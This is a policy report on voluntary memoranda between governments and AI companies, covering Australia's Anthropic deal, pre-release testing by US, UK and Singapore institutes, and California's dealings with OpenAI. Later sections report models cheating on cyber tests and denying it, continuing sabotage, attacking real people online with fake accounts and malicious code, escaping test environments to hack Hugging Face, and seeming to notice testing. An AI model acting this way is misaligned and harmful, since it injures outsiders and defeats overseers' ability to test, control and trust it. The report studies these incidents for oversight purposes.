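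The memorandum contains no sum of money. Mediaweek's *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal* nevertheless described the agreement as "valued at $AU555 billion", roughly a fifth of Australia's annual economic output. The figure is probably a garbled version of Anthropic's own valuation. A newspaper article that Treasury (2026) attached to a brief put that valuation at US$380 billion in February, or A$537 billion, and a slightly different exchange rate would give A$555 billion. A$3 million in credits for Australian research institutions did accompany the signing, but the memorandum doesn't mention them.

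### From the first meetings to an agreed draft

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025. By November officials were discussing a "collaborative arrangement" with the company. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) has released an email from that month in which Helen Wilson, one of its deputy secretaries, updated Anthropic on the government's copyright review and told it whom to contact.

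On 1 December, Ayres's office emailed Anthropic an embargoed copy of the National AI Plan, a day before publication. The email is in a separate release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). A day was too short for Anthropic to influence the plan, and journalists often get embargoed copies too.

On 3 February 2026 an official, Jessica Foote, sent other departments what she called the final drafts of memoranda with leading AI companies and gave them two days to object. In the email, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) released, she explained that officials had adjusted the text to match a letter of authority from the prime minister.

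Three days later an adviser to Charlton sent Anthropic the draft, saying "we have accepted your changes with only two minor exceptions". She also asked what the company thought of a new clause, 5.3. In the signed version, clause 5.3 concerns the public service, and on 11 February the adviser reported that the wording had support in principle across government. The clause with the most obvious commercial value to Anthropic therefore seems to have come from the government.

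Both sides normally edit a joint statement, so the accepted changes alone prove little. They would matter more if, for example, Anthropic had weakened the clause on sharing its infrastructure, which says only that the company "intends to take steps towards" benefits for local industry and researchers. The February draft would show whether Anthropic did so, but the department has not released it.

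Charlton met Amodei at a summit in India on 18 February. *Bilateral* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' brief for the meeting, shows that officials hoped for major investments and a commitment to work with Australia on AI safety. They also wanted to know whether Anthropic would repeat the promises it had made in the United States to cover grid costs, bring new power generation and invest in local communities. They wanted to understand the company's objections to Australian copyright law and what alternatives it had explored outside the Copyright Act.

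### How the data centre expectations entered the memorandum

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) contains five expectations. Developers should:

- serve the national interest, including security and data sovereignty
- bring new clean power and pay their share of grid costs
- use water efficiently
- create good jobs and train Australian workers
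- support local research, including by giving start-ups and researchers computing power on favourable terms.

The Expectations are not legally binding, as the law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* pointed out, but the government gives priority to proposals that match them closely. Energy-intensive projects that don't will lose priority in federal regulatory assessments. Treasury also planned to use the Expectations when screening foreign investment. A company therefore had good reason to care about their wording.

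The emails on this subject were released with the ministers' brief for the signing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). On 11 March, Canberra time, Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary, told Anthropic he wanted to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the government's "proposed Expectations". Early the next morning an official suggested starting by thanking the company for its "previous engagement with us" on them, so Anthropic had already given its views at least once. A manager asked colleagues to give Writer the option of sharing the document, and staff prepared a copy whose file name ended "for MOU discussions".

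The meeting took place at 9.30 that morning. A minister's adviser had suggested using part of the time to discuss "model training", and Anthropic agreed. Notes in another release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) record that the department committed to sending Anthropic the draft Expectations. A colleague who asked about timing was told that the department hadn't promised a date.

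On 18 March the department's AI infrastructure team supplied a few lines for the ministers' brief, including "The department consulted Anthropic on the development of the expectations." The government published the Expectations on 23 March. On 25 March Writer sent Anthropic a "final" version of a document and a copy with tracked changes. In the same exchange, the two sides arranged a meeting on copyright with the Attorney-General's Department. Ayres and Amodei signed the memorandum a week later.

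### Ordinary consultation, or a rule shaped by the company?

Much of the record fits ordinary consultation. A ministry setting conditions for data centres should ask likely investors whether they can meet them, and Anthropic was considering Australia for its own data centres. In the March emails, the department raised the idea of recognising the Expectations in the memorandum. The conditions could be expensive to meet, so a company that had written the policy for itself would probably have left some out.

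Officials were seeking Anthropic's public endorsement while the policy was still a draft, so the company could have made its support depend on the wording. Ministers clearly valued the endorsement, which Ayres and Charlton (2026) welcomed in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* before describing anything else in the memorandum.

The conditions on energy also resemble the American promises that officials had asked about in February. A policy that repeats what one company already does requires little change from that company and may burden its competitors. But Microsoft's own memorandum, three weeks later, also described the company's global approach as consistent with the Expectations, which suggests that they reflect what several large companies were already offering.

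It is unclear who else saw the draft. The National AI Plan promised to develop data centre principles with the states and territories. Hickin (2026), who runs the government's National AI Centre, wrote in *Australia's expectations for data centres* that the policy came out of "consultation with industry". This is an official account, but there seems to be no public list of the companies consulted.

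In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, Ayres and Charlton named the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the Smart Energy Council and the Water Services Association of Australia as supporters of the Expectations, though these groups may have supported the policy only after it came out. The Australian Conservation Foundation was less satisfied, regretting in HVAC&R News' *Federal government releases data centre expectations* that the government had listed no expectations on where to build data centres or on proper consultation with local communities and First Nations.

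Anthropic was probably one of several companies that officials consulted, and nothing released so far shows that it changed the policy. The department still created an avoidable problem by negotiating the endorsement before it had finished the Expectations. It could have published them first and then asked companies to endorse them. Comparing the published version with the 12 March draft and Anthropic's earlier comments would show whether the company got anything it asked for.

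The memorandum gives Anthropic no preference in regulatory decisions. Under the Expectations, however, projects that match them get priority, and Anthropic promises in the memorandum to match them. These terms are compatible if regulators judge each project on its details, but not if a regulator treats the signed promise as evidence that a project qualifies.

### The briefs for ministers and the blacked-out pages

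The ministers' brief for 1 April listed encouraging Anthropic's investment in Australia as the first aim, recognising the signing as the second, and managing AI's effects on the economy and society as the third. Officials explained that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", and that more detailed deals might follow on subjects such as safety and the public service's use of AI. Treasury called it an "umbrella" for further arrangements. This is consistent with the published text, which allows separate arrangements but does not require them. Any later agreements will therefore deserve more scrutiny than the memorandum.

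Treasury officials were more sceptical of the company in their brief for the treasurer, Jim Chalmers. Amodei had asked to meet Chalmers to discuss barriers to training AI in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). Australian law generally requires developers to get permission before training on copyrighted work there. The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*, citing the brief, reported that a proposed investment depended on "clarity of copyright settings". Officials advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to negotiate licences under the existing rules, and disputed the company's claim that American law on the subject was settled.

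The released documents show that the Attorney-General's Department received 57 submissions in its copyright consultation, none of them from Anthropic. The company was not a member of the group the department was consulting. It made its case in meetings instead, where authors and musicians could not read or answer it.

A large part of the record remains hidden. Officials blacked out or withheld:

- the February draft, which appears only as the name of an attachment
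- a paper entitled "Anthropic AI MOU – Engagement Architecture"
- the substance of the notes from 12 March
- nearly all of the proposed approach to discussing the Expectations with Anthropic
- the section of the ministers' brief headed "Sensitivities".

The legal grounds for the redactions include protecting internal deliberation, information given in confidence, commercial value, and security or foreign relations. Some of these are plausible, but departments applied them inconsistently. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) is the same ministers' brief that the industry department released, with different redactions. It shows that Anthropic had indicated Australia was "high on its list" of places for data centres, a line the industry department redacted. Disclosing this would do little damage, since the company had announced on 10 March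 that it was exploring more computing capacity in the country. At least some of the redactions therefore cover harmless material, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

### Microsoft and the wider programme

On 23 April 2026 Ayres signed a memorandum with Microsoft, the second arrangement under the National AI Plan, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) repeats the disclaimers in Anthropic's memorandum, but some of its commitments are firmer. Microsoft "commits to meeting" the Expectations, whereas Anthropic only supports them and promises to align its operations with them. Microsoft also intends to work with the AI Safety Institute on the risks of companion chatbots, such as emotional dependency.

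Ministers welcomed Microsoft's A$25 billion investment on the same day. The memorandum mentions only the A$5 billion that the company had announced in 2023, not the A$25 billion.

Microsoft signed another memorandum in June, this time with Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security. *Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal* (Tarre, 2026) describes the memorandum as covering secure cloud services, cybersecurity, AI and the protection of critical infrastructure.

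Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's memorandum in Australia is with NEXTDC, a data centre company, rather than the national government. Under the memorandum, which is part of the OpenAI for Australia programme, OpenAI "intends to be an initial offtaker" at a planned site in Sydney. This wording is almost as tentative as OpenAI's promise to explore becoming a customer of Stargate UK. El Mercurio counted Australia as part of OpenAI for Countries, so being part of that programme doesn't necessarily mean that a government has signed a memorandum.

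### What followed, and what critics made of it

The voluntary approach to data centres lasted less than four months. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for mandatory national rules. If Anthropic had hoped to prevent binding rules by endorsing the Expectations, it did not succeed. Large data centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they use and meet standards for energy and water efficiency, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The details still depended on consultation.

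The new rules may also matter more than Anthropic's promise. In September the company signed its first Australian data centre lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt site near Brisbane that should open in 2027 (Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*). The Expectations mainly address companies that build and run data centres, rather than tenants such as Anthropic. Anthropic could use the lease to hold its landlord to them, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

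Copyright has caused more anger than the memorandum. In October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training. A year later, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that the government was considering allowing training on local content. David Pocock, an independent senator, accused ministers of a "secret plan" to sell out Australian creators. The newsletter writer Graham Lovelace described the reported terms as A$50 billion of data centre investment and a A$350 million fund for creators.

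Officials have since confirmed part of the link between copyright and investment. At a parliamentary hearing in September, a representative of the Attorney-General's Department called copyright the "key concern" of frontier AI companies and said the department had to consider how to attract their investment. She argued that training in Australia would give the government more leverage over how companies pay rights holders, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). The memorandum doesn't mention copyright, but the emails show that Anthropic's staff discussed the memorandum and arranged copyright meetings with the same officials, sometimes in the same thread.

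The released papers cover only some of these contacts. Ryan (2026), a member of parliament, complained in *Who's in the room?* that federal ministers don't have to publish their diaries, although ministers in most states and territories do. She also counted 46 lobbyists working for Anthropic in Australia. Eastmoney's *Anthropic加大对澳游说投资 推动AI版权规则落地以布局算力投资* (2026) explained that 46 is the total registered across three firms that Anthropic has hired, so some of the lobbyists may do little or no work for Anthropic.

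On the day of the signing, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Wong and Shteyman (*'Better world'*) that making Anthropic's models safe wouldn't be enough if Google's and OpenAI's were not. He wanted Australia to invest substantial money in AI instead of relying on a memorandum without legal force.

Later evidence supports his doubts about voluntary arrangements. An agenda for a safety meeting with Anthropic, released with the March emails, included protocols for reporting a crisis that affected public safety. At the September hearing, Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said the cyber intelligence agency was still learning about AI agents' abnormal behaviour and escapes "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". The directorate already had access to the most advanced models available. Bradshaw suggested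 that training models in Australia could let the government compel companies to hand over their newest models early for testing.

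## Memoranda for testing models before and after release

The United States, Britain and Singapore have signed agreements under which government institutes examine companies' models, although Singapore's doesn't provide early access. These agreements come closer to oversight than any of the other memoranda, but companies can stop cooperating at any time, and events in September 2026 showed Britain that its agreements gave it little protection.

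### The American agreements, from 2024 to CAISI

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described each memorandum as a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

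The agreements continued under the Trump administration, which turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. The revised texts do not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether CAISI gained or lost any rights.

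The emphasis of testing has shifted towards national security. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that companies may give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. With safeguards in place, a model will often refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers learn little about what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. By May CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

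President Trump then ordered a second voluntary scheme, which created a 30-day window for national security agencies to review the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the detailed framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). A month later they still hadn't released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't check whether a company has done what it agreed to.

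### What AISI and Singapore get

AISI's testing predates most of its written agreements with companies. It has tested Google DeepMind's models since November 2023. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, months before Britain signed a memorandum with the company.

The December 2025 memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind is mainly about research. Isaac and Larter wrote that the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two sides would publish joint reports. They chose three subjects:

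- monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble
- the ways a model might harm people's wellbeing while following their instructions correctly
- simulated work tasks that could help predict AI's effects on jobs.

These subjects are useful, but none of them involves checking whether a particular model is ready for release. For that, AISI still relies on established practice and the promise of "priority technical access" in DSIT's broader memorandum.

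Singapore's agreement with Anthropic is weaker on testing. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann signed it on 14 October 2026 with Chng Kai Fong, the top civil servant at the digital ministry. According to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026), it provides for technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Koh reported that an Anthropic executive told reporters that, instead of getting early access, organisations in Singapore could apply to the company's cyber verification programme like anyone else. He also said Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the company to decide what is responsible.

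Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic, whose models it both evaluates and buys. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. More than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GIC and the digital ministry are separate bodies, and there is no sign that the fund has interfered.

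| | CAISI | AISI | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company shares | Major new models, sometimes with safeguards removed | Models; from Google DeepMind, also data and ideas | Technical exchanges; Economic Index data |
| When | Before and after release | Often before release, with no published deadline | No priority access before release |
| Who publishes | No published rule | AISI, or AISI and the company jointly | No published rule |
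| If the company refuses | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

The rules on publication are the vaguest part of the memoranda. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, but most of CAISI's evaluations have had much less publicity. In September 2025 CAISI did publish a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and did not risk losing access.

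The public terms neither give companies a veto over AISI's or CAISI's findings nor rule one out. Private evaluators have sometimes accepted a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review, though it did neither. A public institute should be able to state just as plainly whether a company can block or redact its findings.

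### Refused and delayed access in 2026

Britain's access began to look fragile in June 2026, when temporary US export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shut out foreign users. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

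On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Similar American organisations got access. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to include more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible.

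Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, summarised reports that AISI would not get access to these either. The reason, it soon emerged, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, and a senior American official defended it on the grounds that "they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

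The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In September the American government intervened, whereas critics of voluntary testing usually worry that a company will cut off a tester who embarrasses it. Anthropic may have been quite willing to let AISI test Mythos 5.1. But an American company can honour a memorandum only as far as the American government allows, and none of the British texts deals with this limit. The British government could complain to Washington, and ministers evidently did talk to both Washington and the companies, but Britain had no legal claim against anyone.

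### Does dependence soften the findings?

An institute like AISI needs new access every few months because frontier models go out of date quickly. Without refusing outright, a company that disliked a report could hand over the next model three days before launch instead of three weeks, or withhold the model's written reasoning, and blame a tight schedule. Testers who expect this may choose milder words, wait until after a launch to publish, or leave something out, even if nobody tells them to, and outsiders would probably never find out.

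Publication delays are especially hard to interpret. AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) appeared the following April. Four months is a normal time for writing up research, and Anthropic could act on private feedback much sooner, but it is also long enough for a finding to lose most of its commercial effect.

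The companies also have reasons to cooperate. AISI's testers find weaknesses for them at public expense, and governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't. Refusing without a good excuse would strengthen the case for a law. Companies are therefore unlikely to stop cooperating suddenly, but these reasons do less to prevent small, deniable delays.

The best defence of voluntary access is its results. When AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, no law in Britain, the United States or the European Union gave a public body the right to examine a frontier model before release. If AISI had waited for such a law, it would have seen nothing for years. Instead it has published a good deal, some of it unflattering. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin,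 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

AISI's results on sabotage are more mixed. It found that neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But when testers placed the models in the middle of sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. AISI warned that the models might have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

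This knowledge is valuable, and it makes the claim that AISI is simply a captive of the companies hard to defend. It doesn't show whether AISI would have published more, or sooner, if its access had been secure.

### The October 2026 report on Mythos 5

AISI's most critical publication about a single model resulted from an accident in its own testing. On 28 July 2026 it was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took some of the actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious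 code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after it happened, and called it "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). On 23 October it published a longer investigation into why the model behaved this way.

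In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed the same problem, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The investigators therefore advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the test isn't real.

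Anthropic didn't dispute the main finding. It reviewed the nine runs itself in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, and acknowledged that the model had taken "unsanctioned actions" that affected real people and organisations. It also pointed out that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off and that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then standard in AISI's cyber testing but no longer is.

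The two disagreed about why newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. Better training is the explanation more favorable to Anthropic. But AISI (2026) reported that the newer models also remarked more often that they were in a test, which is a reason not to take the improvement at face value.

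This is evidence of AISI's independence. It published a damaging account of a model from Anthropic, whose cooperation it needed, less than two months after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was also preparing a stock market listing that could value it at up to US$2 trillion. AISI didn't settle for the more favourable explanation of the newer models' behaviour.

It is not a very demanding test, though. AISI could hardly have kept quiet about an incident that affected outsiders, and because it had made mistakes of its own, an investigation that focused on the model's failings also suited it. Anthropic had less reason than most companies to object, because it had disclosed similar incidents itself and its draft prospectus already warned investors that advanced models might resist shutdown. The two organisations also coordinated publication and released their reports on the same day,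 which is sensible practice but means that Anthropic knew what to expect.

The October report did not threaten a launch either. A stronger test would be if AISI found something before release that the company wanted to keep private, and published it in time to affect the launch. There is no clear public example of this.

These events also show how hard it is to detect retaliation. AISI disclosed the incident in August, and Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model in September. The White House's request explains this well, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI. But if the request hadn't leaked, outsiders couldn't have known whether Anthropic was following it or retaliating.

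### What the law now requires

Some duties that used to be voluntary are now law, but they mostly concern information, not access to unreleased models.

- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and request access to a model for its own evaluation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.
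- **California.** State law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office, but doesn't give the state a right to test models before release.
- **United States.** Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The legal basis for this is less clear than in Europe, and it too is a duty to report, not to open a model for testing.

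Of these powers, only the European one could replace a testing memorandum, and it has worked poorly so far. The AI Office has struggled to get access to frontier models, including Mythos, as Constantin noted in the article on Singapore. AISI, which has no such power, had already tested both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The AI Office may have struggled partly because the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, which gives the office less power over a model that only selected partners can use.

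This comparison gives some support to Jonathan Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access to new models if it passed an AI law. But Britain kept its arrangements voluntary and still lost access in September, because of a decision in Washington. American policy seems to explain more of what happened in 2026 than the choice between a statute and a memorandum does.

The memoranda therefore remain useful. Governments can use legal powers to obtain documents, incident reports and perhaps a copy of the model, but testers also need versions without safeguards, help from the company's engineers, and time before launch, which are easier to get from a willing company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening Trump's order so that officials rely on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

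A modest British law could require companies that sell frontier models in Britain to give AISI access by a fixed time before release, and state that AISI alone decides what to publish. Memoranda could then settle the practical details. The law couldn't override an American export ban, but it would make it harder for a company to delay access quietly. AISI's staff would also have less reason to worry that what they write about one model will affect their access to the next.

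## California as regulator, litigant and customer of the same companies

California has more legal power than Britain over OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. It also buys from both companies. In little more than a year, the state's attorney general signed a memorandum with OpenAI and then sued the company, a state law on frontier AI took effect, and the governor's officials arranged discounts on Claude and ChatGPT.

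### The attorney general's memorandum with OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public mission. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in California, so he could have gone to court to oppose the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the terms on which he agreed not to object. OpenAI needed something from him, which probably explains why the text is so much more specific than DSIT's memoranda. Its main commitments on control and safety are:

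- The nonprofit controls the company, and alone appoints its directors, for as long as it holds a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
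- Senior company staff will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors twice a year.
- The nonprofit will give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California.

This memorandum is written to bind both sides, despite its title. The signatories confirm that they can "bind their respective Party", disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. It contains none of the disclaimers in the British texts. But it sets no penalty for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He also conditioned his decision on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. False information would give him grounds to reopen the matter, although unwinding a completed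 restructuring of this size would be very difficult.

The 21 days' notice gives Bonta time to study a change, with experts paid for by the nonprofit, and to use his powers under charity law if he wants to stop it, but the notice itself doesn't give him a veto. The promise of nonprofit control is also conditional, because the nonprofit's board can give up the special shares.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would really be in charge. It would own only about 26% of the company, according to *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, a CalMatters article republished by San Jose Inside, in which experts described numerous ways the business could end up "calling the shots". Not For Private Gain, a group that had objected to the restructuring, counted 20 concessions won by the attorneys general of California and Delaware in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It considered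 the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

Pressure on Bonta continued after the signing. In a letter of May 2026, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

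The memorandum also mixes supervision with economic promotion. It opens by listing the jobs, tax revenue and economic growth that OpenAI brings to California. Keeping the headquarters in the state helps preserve the attorney general's authority over the company, but the passages about jobs are unrelated to protecting a charity.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are both well above the revenue threshold. Such a company must:

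- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

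The law also protects employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents could therefore break into another company's computers without necessarily triggering the duty to report.

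### Two discounts and a lawsuit

On 29 June 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom announced that state agencies could buy Claude at half price per seat. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) adds that Anthropic would train staff for free and that its developers would advise agencies on using the tool. Cities and counties got the same offer. The same press release promotes SB 53, which regulates Anthropic, as one of the governor's achievements. DSIT had similarly announced AISI's new name together with the Anthropic memorandum.

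Several agencies were already using Claude. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) lists customer service at the motor vehicles department, internal work on Medicaid at the health care department, and cybersecurity at OES and the technology department. Agencies buy through the technology department's new portal, so they don't each have to run a long procurement.

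In July several of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these main allegations:

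- Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company.
- In the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped from the test environment.
- OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, while knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment.
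- OpenAI's agents made similar attacks elsewhere, including on foreign government databases of health information and on OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had found. He cited OpenAI's technical and independent reports on the incident and its stronger safeguards. He has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and Bonta doesn't appear to have sued it. But the suit is also about misleading statements and withheld information, which don't follow from the technical problem.

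Bonta relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which the complaint's title page cites instead of SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still become part of the case. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. Misleading statements could lead to a much larger penalty, because California courts can count violations by the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either penalty.

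The October 2025 memorandum allowed this lawsuit because it reserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, but it doesn't seem to have done much to prevent the problem. The safety committee's power to halt a release is little help when a model causes harm before release, though the committee also oversees development. Bonta's office evidently didn't learn enough from the quarterly meetings, since it resorted to subpoenas. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee was supposed to oversee safety.

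On 1 December, fifteen days after Bonta sued, the technology department completed its ChatGPT deal with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026). The deal also covers OpenAI's API, which lets agencies build the company's models into their own services. Neither side disclosed a total value, and each agency decides whether to buy.

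In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published on 10 September, OpenAI had already offered every state the terms California received, with no monthly fee, half-price usage and no minimum commitment. California's agreement mainly made this existing offer easier to buy. The earlier offer is evidence against the suspicion, prompted by the agreement's timing, that OpenAI cut its price to placate the state.

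### The federal discounts

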